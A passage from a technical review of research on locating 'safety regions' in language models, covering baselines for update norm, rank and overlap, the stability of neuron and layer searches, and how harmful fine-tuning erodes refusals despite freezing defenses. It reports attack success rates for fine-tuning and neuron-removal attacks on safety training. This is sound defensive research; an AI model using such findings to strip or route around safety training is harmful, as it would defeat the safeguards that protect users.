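Two updates with the same norm may not teach a model a task equally well. A projection may remove the part of an update that the task needs, which a shrunken copy would keep at reduced size, or it may keep more of that part than the shrunken copy does. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety comparisons should start from a specific goal for task performance, because otherwise the choice of training settings is arbitrary.

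The experiment compared ordinary LoRA with Safe LoRA on four models and four tasks with checkable answers. Training used four combinations of settings and ran for up to five passes through the data. Llama-Guard scored the answers to 1,840 safety questions. One set of results compares the version of each method that had the best task accuracy, for each model and task. These pairs are not strictly matched on accuracy, but in seven of the 16 the two accuracies are within one percentage point.

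| Model | Task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 85.6% | 85.6% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 90.8% | 90.7% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BoolQ | 87.3% | 86.6% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | BoolQ | 90.1% | 89.9% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
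| Qwen3-8B | ARC | 91.0% | 91.8% | 35.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | BoolQ | 91.3% | 90.9% | 7.1% | 8.2% |

At nearly equal accuracy, Safe LoRA was safer in three pairs, about the same in two and less safe in two. These results are partly unreliable because ARC and BoolQ train a model to answer with a single letter or word, and some of the models then answered safety questions the same way. Llama-Guard rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Only the Llama-3.1-8B pair on GSM8K doesn't have this problem, and in that pair Safe LoRA halved the rate of harmful answers.

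The safest version of Safe LoRA shows why matching matters. On the same model and task, it lowered harmful answers further, to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. The original model scored 45.9%, so this version lost most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

Adding a shrunken LoRA model to this comparison would take little compute. The researcher multiplies one finished update by several values of λ between 0 and 1, then plots refusal against task accuracy for each. If a projection's result lies above that curve, the projection has done more than shrink the update. The researcher should choose the projection's settings on one set of questions and measure its score on another, because otherwise the best of many versions will look better than it is.

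Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then declined, although Llama-3.2-1B was an exception. Updates usually grow with training, so on harmless data a larger update can be safer than a smaller one. A control that ends training early to match an update's norm could therefore stop when the model is most harmful, which would make the defense look better by comparison.

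Every run records training loss, which can substitute for task performance when the data is harmless. But if the data includes harmful examples, a successful defense may raise the loss on those examples, so matching runs on total loss would penalize the defense for working. The runs should instead have matching performance on held-out examples of the legitimate task alone.

Matching the training settings is an even weaker control for update size. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied whether defenses against one risk increase others. They compared four defenses with ordinary training on mathematics, using the same learning rate, batch size, number of steps and broad choice of trainable parameters. Ordinary training produced at most about a third of the increase in the other risk seen with the defenses, and in two cases that risk fell. This is useful evidence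 that the increases were not just an effect of training in general. But different data can produce updates of very different sizes under identical settings, so studies also need to report the norms of the updates.

### Baselines for rank and overlap

Some localization claims rest on the shape of an update rather than on behavior. If alignment training changes a matrix in only a few strong directions, those directions may look like a safety subspace. Altaf shows that the impression depends on the measure. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an instruction-tuning update used 97% of the available directions, counting all those with at least 1% of the top direction's strength. Random noise used 99.6%. Stable rank, which gives more weight to the strongest directions, is

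‖ΔW‖²_F / σ₁²,

where the numerator is the squared update norm and σ₁ is the largest singular value of ΔW. As a share of the maximum, it was 0.097 for the update and 0.436 for noise. By the first measure the update looks almost random, and by the second it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise.

An update can differ from random noise without being related to safety. Training on Wikipedia gave a stable rank of 0.093 and training on computer code gave 0.094, nearly the same as instruction tuning. Altaf also used direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The stable rank was 0.053 with real preferences and 0.055 with half of them swapped at random, which left nothing consistent to learn. Fine-tuning in general produces a few strong directions, so a claim about alignment needs a comparison with training that has no alignment content.

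Random noise is also a poor behavioral control, even when it has the same norm as the real update. In one of Altaf's tests, adding a random update of the same size as the real one cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%. A model with that much damage may produce neither refusals nor usable harmful answers. Random subspaces are a better control because they keep part of the actual update.

Overlap between two subspaces needs a baseline as well. Ponkshe and colleagues measure it as

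overlap = ‖QᵥᵀQ_w‖² / min(kᵥ, k_w),

where the columns of Qᵥ and Q_w are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and kᵥ and k_w are their dimensions. The value is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by max(kᵥ, k_w)/d on average. Two subspaces with 1,000 dimensions each in a space of 4,000 would therefore score 0.25 by chance.

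All the pairs of updates compared overlapped more than chance, which on its own might suggest a shared safety subspace. If safety had its own subspace, though, safety training and harmful training should both have changed it, and their updates should have overlapped the most. Instead, the harmful update in the aligned models overlapped most with the update from mathematics training, not with the alignment update, and in the models trained only on safe responses, the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematics updates.

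## Repeating the search with other data and seeds

Li and colleagues call it convergent identifiability when different datasets lead to the same region. Testing for this requires no harmful fine-tuning, so it usually takes much less compute than a matched control.

### How to repeat a search

The researcher keeps the original model and the search settings fixed and changes one thing at a time:

1. A new random seed with the same prompts measures the noise of the search itself. This matters for methods that train something, such as a probe. SNIP and Wanda train nothing, so for them a seed only decides which prompts enter the dataset.
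2. A new sample of prompts from the same source measures sampling noise.
3. Prompts from a different source show whether the region depends on one dataset's style or subject matter.
4. Prompts about a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, show whether each kind has its own region.
5. Harmless prompts, or a search for a different behavior, show how much of the region has nothing to do with safety.

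All datasets should have the same number of prompts, because some methods, such as the neuron search of Zhao and colleagues, can find a smaller region when given more prompts. If one region is half the size of another, their IoU cannot exceed 0.5, even if the larger region contains all of the smaller one.

### Overlap by chance

Two random sets that each hold a fraction q of a model's N weights share q²N weights on average and together cover (2q − q²)N. Their expected IoU is therefore about

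q / (2 − q),

which is 0.5% at q = 1%, 2.6% at q = 5% and 11% at q = 20%. For ten random sets it is practically zero. Even at q = 20%, it is about one in nine million.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) shows why overlap should be compared with a random baseline. It looked for neurons that help BERT, an older language model, recognize text written by various AI systems. The sets of neurons for different systems overlapped 24 times as much as expected by chance, although their mean IoU was only 0.073. Random sets of the same sizes would have had an IoU of about 0.003.

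The baseline is different for whole layers. Two blocks of seven neighboring layers, placed at random in a 32-layer model, have an average IoU of about 0.19. The average is higher if both blocks must lie near the middle.

For weights, chance is too low a baseline for overlap. The SNIP and Wanda scores both include the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the data, so large weights have an advantage in every search. Even two searches on unrelated harmless texts would probably overlap far more than chance. The fifth kind of repetition tests for this.

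### Four methods and ten datasets

Li and colleagues tested the weight scores of Wei and colleagues (SNIP and Wanda, counted as one method), the neurons of Zhao and colleagues (which they call SafeNeuron), the published safety layers, and NLSR. NLSR trains a LoRA adapter for safety, strengthens its effect by extrapolation, reduces its rank, and selects the largest 20% of the numbers in the adapter's two matrices.

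For the weights, neurons and adapters, they used the original paper's dataset and nine new samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers about harmful subjects. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. They then calculated a single IoU for all ten regions.

A ten-way IoU is strict, because a parameter missing from one region drops out of the intersection, while a parameter found only once still enlarges the union. The following arithmetic, which is not in their paper, makes the numbers easier to judge. Suppose that n regions of equal size share a core, which makes up a fraction c of each, and that no other parameter appears in more than one region. Measured in units of one region, the intersection is c and the union is c + n(1 − c). Therefore

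IoU = c / (c + n(1 − c)), and c = n · IoU / (1 + (n − 1) · IoU).

An IoU of 0.29 across ten regions is compatible with a shared core that makes up 80% of each region, and an IoU of 0.01 with a core of 9%. Two regions that share only an 80% core have an IoU of 0.67, so the same regions could look fairly similar in pairs but very different as a group of ten.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that leftover parameters never coincide. If some parameters appear in several regions but not all, the union is smaller, and so is the core that fits a given IoU. The lower limit is n · IoU / (n − 1 + IoU), reached when every leftover parameter appears in nine of the ten regions. For an IoU of 0.29, the core makes up between 31% and 80% of each region.

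The table gives the reported IoU values and the largest core compatible with each. The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover four models and several cutoffs. The last two columns show the same comparison after removing parameters that the same method found important for harmless instructions.

| Method | Model | IoU | Largest core | IoU without utility parameters | Largest core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
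| SNIP | Four models | 0.28–0.46 | 80–89% | 0.15–0.26 | 64–78% |
| Wanda | Four models | 0.55–0.72 | 92–96% | 0.25–0.37 | 77–85% |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 94% | 0.16 | 66% |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 93% | 0.19 | 70% |
| SafeNeuron | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 93% | 0.17 | 67% |
| SafeNeuron | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.48 | 90% | 0.14 | 62% |
| NLSR | Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 86% | 0.08 | 47% |
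| NLSR | Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 9% | 0.001 | 1% |
| NLSR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 89% | 0.09 | 50% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to each dataset rather than universal safety mechanisms. For most of the regions before subtraction, the results don't support so strong a conclusion. The overlap is far above chance, and ten regions with an IoU of 0.6 must have most of their parameters in common. Reporting how many of the ten searches found each parameter would show where the size of the core falls between its two limits.

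The result for NLSR on Mistral is low, but this may be because of how LoRA stores an update. Many pairs of matrices give the same update BA, since (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix R. Two training runs could therefore make the same change to the model with the largest entries of B and A in different positions. Comparing the products BA, or the subspaces they span, would avoid this problem.

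Larger regions overlapped more. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%. If a small fixed group of weights carried safety and always scored highest, the smallest regions should have overlapped most. Because overlap varied with region size, methods should also be compared at equal sizes, which the table does not do.

The reported error margins for SNIP and Wanda, 0.003 to 0.01, understate how much the search results can vary, because each of the five random seeds redrew only the original dataset and left the other nine unchanged.

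### What the searches have in common

The fall in IoU after subtraction reveals what the ten searches agreed on. Take SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B-Chat and set the size of the union to 1. All ten searches found 0.62 of it, and the other 0.38 was missing from at least one search. After subtraction, the IoU was 0.16. Even if the subtraction removed none of the 0.38, the common part x that survived must satisfy

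x / (x + 0.38) = 0.16,

so x is about 0.07. At least 88% of the neurons that all ten searches found were therefore also important for harmless instructions. This holds whatever the sizes of the regions and however the leftovers coincide. The same calculation gives at least 82% to 85% for the other three models.

For weights, the minimum is 46% with SNIP and 72% with Wanda on Llama-2-7B-Chat, when the search keeps the top 1% for safety and removes the top 2% for utility. A random list of 2% of the weights would remove about 2% of the common part.

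The stable parameters in these regions are thus mostly ones that the model also uses for ordinary requests. Freezing them might still preserve refusals, but probably by keeping the model's general processing close to the original. The parameters that serve only safety, which the ablation studies found so important, vary much more from one dataset to another.

### Changing the source or the kind of harm

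The ten datasets used for SNIP, Wanda and SafeNeuron came from only two sources, so they were less varied than ten datasets could be. The source of the last dataset Li and colleagues added affected how much the IoU fell. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after subtraction, the IoU fell by 3.3% when that dataset was a ninth PKU-SafeRLHF sample and by 23.7% when it was the original dataset.

Adding more regions to the comparison can never raise the IoU, so a slow decline is weak evidence of convergence. The IoU of the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples must have been about 0.25, because adding the original dataset lowered it by a further 23.7%, to 0.19. Most of the disagreement therefore already existed between samples from one source with nearly identical average meaning. Larger samples might reduce this disagreement, but they would not remove the difference between sources.

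Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm. They used five for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron. For every pair of datasets, they compared the similarity of the prompts with the overlap of the regions after subtraction. The correlation was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

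The weight scores therefore seem to depend partly on the subject of the prompts. If so, freezing a region found with cybercrime prompts might protect refusals about drugs less well. But the evidence is weak, because five categories give only ten pairs and each category appears in four of them. The reported p-values, 0.01 to 0.13, were calculated as if the pairs were independent. A better test would shuffle the category labels and recalculate the correlation each time. Five categories can be ordered in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be about 0.008.

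### The published safety layers

The search for safety layers gave stable results in its first stage, which compares the model's internal vectors for harmless and harmful questions. Li and colleagues used ten different sets of 100 harmful questions and saw the same three phases at nearly the same depths in all four models. This suggests that the models begin to distinguish the two kinds of question at a consistent depth. The result is weaker evidence about refusal, because Lee and colleagues found that base models without safety training separate harmful from harmless prompts almost as well.

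Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which sets the exact edges of the block by scaling layers and counting refusals of harmless questions. The code for counting refusals was not available, so they tried counting them with refusal phrases and with GPT-4 as a judge. Neither method gave the published number of refusals for the unscaled Llama-2 model. For Phi-3-mini, the upper edge appeared to be the model's last layer instead of the published one.

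Poor scoring is unlikely to explain the failure. One of the researchers labeled 100 answers from each model by hand. Agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.88 to 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.70 to 0.93 for refusal phrases.

They then fixed the lower edge and searched for the upper one with the original 731 questions and two new sets of the same size. On Llama-2, the new sets produced several peaks, and the candidate edges were layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. On Llama-3, the candidates were layers 13, 16 and 28. On Gemma-2B, the original questions gave a smooth curve with no clear edge, and on Phi-3-mini, the new sets gave no minimum to mark an edge.

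In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), another group used a similar procedure and came closer to the published block. They rescaled layers from the 11th upward and measured the change in refusals of harmless questions. For Llama-3 they chose the 13th layer, which is the last layer of the published block (layers 6 to 12, counting from 0). This is only weak support, because a search starting at the 11th layer could not have chosen most of the block.

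*Localizing Safety Alignment* found the same region, around layers 8 to 11, in both model pairs it studied. Repeating a search on one model with new data cannot show whether the region is the same across models. However, the two pairs were similar in size, and the test sets were small and had been filtered to sharpen the contrast between aligned and base models.

### Searches that gave stable results

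*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, reports that different training runs produce essentially the same safety neurons. The researchers repeated instruction tuning and safety training with five random seeds and took the top 20,000 neurons from each run. The overlap between runs and the correlation between their rankings both exceeded 95%.

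Chen and colleagues varied the training that produced the safety behavior, while Li and colleagues kept the finished model fixed and varied the prompts used to search it. Their findings are compatible despite appearing to conflict, because a search can return the same result for five similarly trained models and still depend on its prompts. Chen and colleagues' training method, (IA)³, also limited how far the runs could diverge, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. They say they don't know whether their result would hold for full fine-tuning.

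The two measures also make the results look further apart than they are. Ten regions with a 95% core and no other overlap would have a ten-way IoU of 0.66, within the range that Li and colleagues found for Wanda.

The neurons Chen and colleagues found were stable but not specific to safety. When the researchers trained the models for helpfulness instead, about 15,000 of the neurons they found were also safety neurons. If each list had 20,000 neurons, the helpfulness search found three quarters of the safety neurons. Two random lists of that length in Llama-2-7B would share about 1,100 neurons.

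*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports stable neurons, this time with different search data. The method trains a probe in each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and selects the neurons with unusually large positive weights in the probe. It then trains groups of these neurons so that the model refuses more reliably. Across ten models, the pairwise IoU of the selected neurons averaged 77% between probe seeds and 90% between two sets of harmful prompts.

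Under the same assumptions as before, these would correspond to ten-way values of about 0.40 and 0.65, so the seed result is no better than some that Li and colleagues describe as low to moderate. Oddly, a new seed changed the region more than new data did. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the seed effect mainly to neurons that are near the cutoff or can substitute for one another.

The 90% may make the result look stronger than it is, because only the harmful prompts changed. The harmless prompts always came from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning questions, so both probes could have relied on the same differences between those questions and other prompts. Replacing the harmless prompts as well would test this.

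Instability also occurs outside safety research. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in data or settings produce very different circuits, the networks of components said to perform a task. They recommend that studies routinely report how stable their circuits are.

Voting can also make a search more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which studied image models, repeated each search on many reduced versions of the data and kept only components that were selected often enough. Across 40 seeds and 100 image classes, the mean pairwise IoU was 0.973. A safety search could likewise keep only the weights found with at least eight of ten datasets. Voting removes borderline cases, but it would also keep any weight that scores highly on every kind of text, so the list would still need ablation and freezing controls.

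### Whether different regions protect equally well

Low overlap doesn't prove that a defense will fail. Several neurons may do nearly the same job, so small differences in the data may decide which of them pass the cutoff. Li and colleagues suggest that a safety region could lack a precise boundary, in which case two searches might each find a different but adequate part of it. Two regions may also protect equally well because the part they share provides all the protection, or because freezing any region of that size would have helped.

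High overlap doesn't guarantee success either. Lee and colleagues chose which layers to freeze using transition depths that were similar across random seeds, but the freeze still failed at 100 harmful examples.

Chen and colleagues found neurons with several sets of prompts, then used activation patching to compare how each set of neurons affected safety, rather than which neurons it contained. Neurons found with similar kinds of prompts had similar effects. This suggests that some differences in which neurons a search finds are harmless, although activation patching doesn't test the effect of protecting neurons during fine-tuning.

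The direct experiment is to freeze a region found on one dataset and test refusals on another. Suppose a researcher finds region A with cybercrime prompts and region B with drug prompts. The fine-tuning data must weaken refusals of both kinds of prompt in the unprotected model. The researcher then fine-tunes one copy with A frozen, one with B frozen, and others with random regions of the same size frozen, and tests every copy on new cybercrime and drug prompts.

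| Freezing A preserves | Freezing B preserves | Random regions preserve | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of refusal | Both | Neither | The regions are interchangeable, or their shared core protects both |
| Cybercrime refusals only | Drug refusals only | Neither | Each kind of harm has its own region |
| Both | Both | Both | Generic regularization |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | The defense fails with this data and dose |

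Two more runs can separate the explanations in the first row. One freezes only the parameters that A and B share, and the other freezes only those unique to A. Each run needs controls that freeze the same number of randomly chosen parameters. If freezing the shared part protects as well as freezing all of A, it hardly matters that the rest of A changes between searches, and a defense could freeze fewer parameters. If freezing the part unique to A also protects both kinds of refusal, the regions probably contain parameters that can substitute for each other.

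With 19 random regions, the basic experiment takes 22 training runs, including the unprotected one. Testing more kinds of harmful requests requires only more prompts after training, if the fine-tuning data weakens refusals of those requests too.

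## Tracking the region through fine-tuning

A search that reliably finds the same region in an unchanged model may find a different one after fine-tuning. Tracking the region through training helps determine why a model stopped refusing and whether protecting the region could have prevented the change.

### Three ways a region can stop working

| What happens | What a researcher would see | Would freezing the region help? |
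|---|---|---|
| Training changes the region's own weights | Putting the original weights back into the region restores refusals | Yes, unless training then finds another route |
| Other parameters take over the region's role | The model still refuses, but ablating the old region no longer stops it | Little, because refusal no longer depends on the region |
| Other parameters bypass an intact region | The region gives the same output as before on the same text, but the model complies | No |

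Two or all three of these can happen in one training run. How far the weights moved does not show which ones happened, because fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every unfrozen weight. The test in the first row is more informative, but it needs a matched control that restores an equal number of weights elsewhere.

Freezing rules out the first case but doesn't guarantee that the region behaves as before. Take a simplified neuron that outputs max(0, w·x), with frozen weights w = (2, −1). On a harmful request, the layers below send it x = (1, 1), so it outputs 1. If fine-tuning changes those layers so that they send (0, 1) instead, w·x is −1 and the neuron outputs 0, so it no longer responds to the request even though its weights are the same.

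This can affect any defense that freezes a block in the middle of the model. If layers 6 to 12 are frozen, fine-tuning layers 0 to 5 can still change the block's input. This cannot happen if the defense also freezes the input embeddings and every layer below the block, because the frozen layers then compute exactly what they did before on any given text.

If the frozen block is in the middle of the model, a researcher can test the effect of its inputs by copying the original model's internal state into the fine-tuned model just below the block. The frozen layers then produce their original outputs. If refusals return, changes in the layers below the block caused the loss. If they don't, the layers above are overriding the block's outputs.

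### Separating movement from noise

To measure whether a region moved, the researcher searches for it again at several points in training:

1. Fix the region's size and the target responses before training. The responses should be the original model's refusals, since new answers from a model that has begun to comply would change the identification dataset too.
2. Draw several samples of prompts and run the search on the original model with each. The overlap between these regions is the baseline.
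3. Save checkpoints during fine-tuning and run the same searches on each one.
4. Compare regions found with different samples, such as sample A on the original model and sample B on the checkpoint. These pairs contain the same sampling noise as the baseline pairs.
5. Repeat the procedure on a fine-tuning run that leaves refusals intact, to see how much the region moves when no safety is lost.

Five samples give ten baseline pairs and 20 before-and-after pairs. An average before-and-after IoU of 0.60 indicates almost no movement if the baseline is 0.62, but it indicates that much of the region has changed if the baseline is 0.90. In *NeST*, a new random seed alone reduced the neuron search's overlap to 77%, so a before-and-after overlap of 77% with that method would be no evidence that fine-tuning had moved anything.

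Using the same prompts before and after training reduces sampling noise but makes the baseline misleading. SNIP and Wanda involve no randomness, so two searches of an unchanged model with the same prompts have an IoU of exactly 1. Any fine-tuning then makes the region appear to have moved, because even tiny weight changes push some parameters across the cutoff. When the prompts are the same, the run from step 5 is the better baseline.

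### Units that change category

Li and Kim sorted the units of Llama-2-7B-Chat into their four categories, fine-tuned the model on Dolly, and sorted the units again. They called the result attribute transfer. The table gives each group as a percentage of all units.

| Category before training | Safety only after | Complex after | Utility only after | Redundant after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
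| Safety only | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Complex (both purposes) | 0.00 | 69.19 | 1.32 | 0.05 | 70.57 |
| Utility only | 0.00 | 1.12 | 12.14 | 0.01 | 13.27 |
| Redundant | 0.00 | 7.44 | 0.05 | 7.38 | 14.86 |
| Total after | 0.45 | 78.60 | 13.51 | 7.44 | 100 |

About 66% of the safety-only units changed category. Li and Kim conclude that fine-tuning gains utility by converting units that had contributed to safety. However, every safety-only unit that changed became complex, so it still counted as contributing to safety. Of all the units that contributed to safety before fine-tuning, alone or with utility, 98% still did afterward. The share of all units contributing to safety rose from 72% to 79%, mainly because half of the redundant units became complex.

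The safety-only region also shrank more than it moved. It fell from 1.30% to 0.45%, and nearly all of the new region lies inside the old one. The IoU of the two regions is 0.44 / (1.30 + 0.45 − 0.44), or 0.34, close to the maximum of 0.35 for regions of these sizes. There is no sign that other units took over the safety-only role.

The analysis has no baseline from repeated searches of the unchanged model. Random noise is unlikely to explain the whole change, because it would probably move units in both directions, and hardly any entered the safety-only category. A general shift in the scores or a stricter cutoff after training could explain it. A unit's category depends on the difference between its safety and utility scores, so a unit can leave the safety-only category just by becoming more useful for ordinary instructions, which the model learns to follow from Dolly.

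Ablating the 0.85% in the fine-tuned model could test this. If the model's remaining refusals mostly disappeared, those units would still be necessary for refusal, whatever their new category.

Li and Kim also report that freezing reduced these conversions, but they do not say it eliminated them. A frozen unit can still change category because Li and Kim's importance score depends partly on the signal passing through the unit, which freezing does not hold constant.

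### Updating the region during training

Some defenses repeat the search during fine-tuning, on the assumption that the first result will go out of date. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier in each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts and selected the 5% of neurons with the largest weights toward "harmful". They then trained the model to refuse even with those neurons switched off, and repeated the search every 200 steps. The aim is to spread refusal over more neurons, so that removing a few no longer disables it.

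They tested different intervals between searches while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows attack success for two methods, one that removes neurons from the finished model and one that rewrites the prompt.

| Steps between searches | Attack success, neurons removed | Attack success, rewritten prompts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 1% | 2,628 s |
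| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1,427 s |
| 200 | 4% | 1% | 829 s |
| 400 | 10% | 4% | 673 s |
| 800 | 26% | 14% | 619 s |

Updating the region more often clearly helped this defense, but perhaps not because the old regions had gone out of date. With more frequent searches, training also switches off more distinct neurons in total. Switching off a new random 5% of neurons at each interval would test whether variety alone gives the same benefit. Measuring the overlap between successive regions would show directly how fast they changed.

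Gao and colleagues also replaced their repeated search with a single search before training, which raised attack success against neuron removal from 4% to 29%. But the single search came from another defense, SafeNeuron, which selects neurons differently, so the comparison changed both the timing and the method. (This SafeNeuron is unrelated to the neuron search that Li and colleagues call by the same name.) A cleaner test would run the classifier search only once, before training.

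Even a clear result would apply mainly to training like NeuronGuard's. NeuronGuard is designed to push refusal into new neurons, so its regions should move. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't designed to do this, so a fixed region might stay accurate for longer.

The results show that other neurons can learn to carry refusal. Attacks that removed neurons succeeded 71% of the time after refusal training alone, compared with 4% after the full method. The full method switches off neurons during training and adds a penalty that keeps the model's answers similar with and without the selected neurons. Without the penalty, attacks succeeded 78% of the time, so switching off neurons was not enough by itself.

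### Changes in the last layers

Guo and colleagues tracked how sensitive refusals were to changes in each of the model's weight matrices. For each matrix, they computed the gradient g of the log-probability of a refusal and averaged the products ggᵀ over 100 harmful prompts. The largest eigenvalue of this average, which they call sharpness, measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction.

The researchers used a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had received extra safety training. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the success rate of attacks on it from 0% to about 60%. Sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. For comparison, they trained a model on science questions and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca too. The sharpness of correct answers rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix.

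Sharpness partly follows from the loss of refusals, and it does not measure how far the weights moved. The gradient of a log-probability is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. A model that has stopped refusing therefore tends to show higher sharpness for refusals, wherever in the model the damage occurred. This could explain some of the gap between 11.2 and 1.2, but it doesn't explain why sharpness rose at the end of the model and fell in the middle.

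Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the internal state at every layer, to see which first words each state favored. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This fits the third case, in which the refusal signal survives but something else outweighs it.

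The activation patching is weaker evidence about location. Copying the safe model's state after the last layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores, but this was almost guaranteed because only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that layer. Copying the state at earlier layers restored less, which is a more useful finding.

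### Layer-by-layer patching

Lee and colleagues used a more complete form of patching to find their transition depth. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model side by side on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's entire internal state with the original's, for the whole prompt and each new token of the answer.

Repeating this at different layers gives a curve of refusal rate against depth. The floor is the refusal rate without patching, and the ceiling is the rate when the original model's state replaces the state at the last layer. The transition depth is the first tested layer where the refusal rate reaches half the ceiling. As a control, the researchers inserted the original model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt, and the refusal rate stayed near the floor.

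After Llama-3.1-8B had trained on 100 harmful examples, its refusal rate jumped from 0–5% when the original model's state was patched in at layer 12 to 77–91% when it was patched in at layer 15. The layers above 15 still had their fine-tuned weights, so the changes to those layers were not enough to prevent refusal when they received the original model's state. The changes that stopped the model from refusing therefore had to be in layer 15 or below.

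Guo and colleagues found the strongest effect in much later layers of a model from the same family, but they replaced the state of only one token, the last before the answer. The layers above could still read altered information from the rest of the prompt. The two studies also used different forms of fine-tuning and different training data, which was harmless in one and harmful in the other. They may therefore have measured different damage.

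Transition depth also differs from where the weights changed most. In four models, Lee and colleagues found that the bulk of the weight update was deeper after 100 harmful examples than after 50, but the average transition depth was the same. Transition depth also doesn't mark where the original model finishes producing a refusal. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from different layers of the original models, the last layer that contributed to refusal was above the transition in two models and below it in the other two.

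### Moving the frozen boundary

Lee and colleagues then froze increasing numbers of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, starting from the bottom, trained it again on 100 harmful examples, and measured the transition depth each time. In this design, patching a frozen layer changes nothing because its state is already identical to the original model's, so the transition must lie above the frozen layers.

| Layers frozen | Lowest possible transition | Transition depth in three runs |
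|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 6 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 12 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 18 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 24 | 29, 30, 29 |
| 0–27 | 28 | 30, 30, above 30 |

Freezing layers 0 to 5 had no effect on the transition, so a freeze does not automatically push it upward. Freezing layers 0 to 17, which included the original transition, moved it to layer 27 or 28. The transition had to move above the frozen layers, but it could have stopped at layer 18. Patching layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost no refusals.

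This shift of 12 or 13 layers is much larger than the variation across seeds. In a separate set of runs with nothing frozen, the same model's transition depth had a standard deviation of about 3.5 layers. The shift also doesn't depend on setting the cutoff at half the ceiling, since cutoffs of a quarter and three quarters gave nearly the same depths.

Patching in the opposite direction supports the result. The researchers took states from the model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen and copied them into the original model. At layers 28, 30 and 31, this reduced refusal from 93–95% to zero, while states from a model trained on harmless data reduced it only to 70–85%. The top-layer states of the partly frozen model could therefore suppress refusal in an otherwise undamaged model.

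The other five models had smaller shifts. Each was tested with a single frozen boundary.

| Model | Layers frozen | Transition, nothing frozen | Lowest possible with the freeze | Transition with the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 | 15, 15, 15 | 16 | 17, 17, 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 | 15, 15, 18 | 17 | 18, 18, 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 | 19, 19, 19 | 21 | 23, 22, 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 | 31, 31, 31 | 32 | 35, 36, 37–40 |
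| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 | 36, 40, 40 | 40 | 43, 43, 43 |

In Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, the transition is only one layer above the lowest possible position. The measurements without a freeze covered only every third layer in these models, and every fourth or fifth in the larger ones, so a difference of two layers may be partly due to this spacing. In Yi, two of the three original transitions were already above the frozen layers. These results show that training could remove refusals using the unfrozen layers. Only Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, provides good evidence that the damage appeared somewhere clearly different.

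### When almost nothing can change

If the effect of fine-tuning moves to other parameters when some are frozen, freezing enough parameters should eventually stop it, and in the two OLMo-2 models it did. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-7B still refused 66–73% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90–96%. Llama-Guard rated none of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe.

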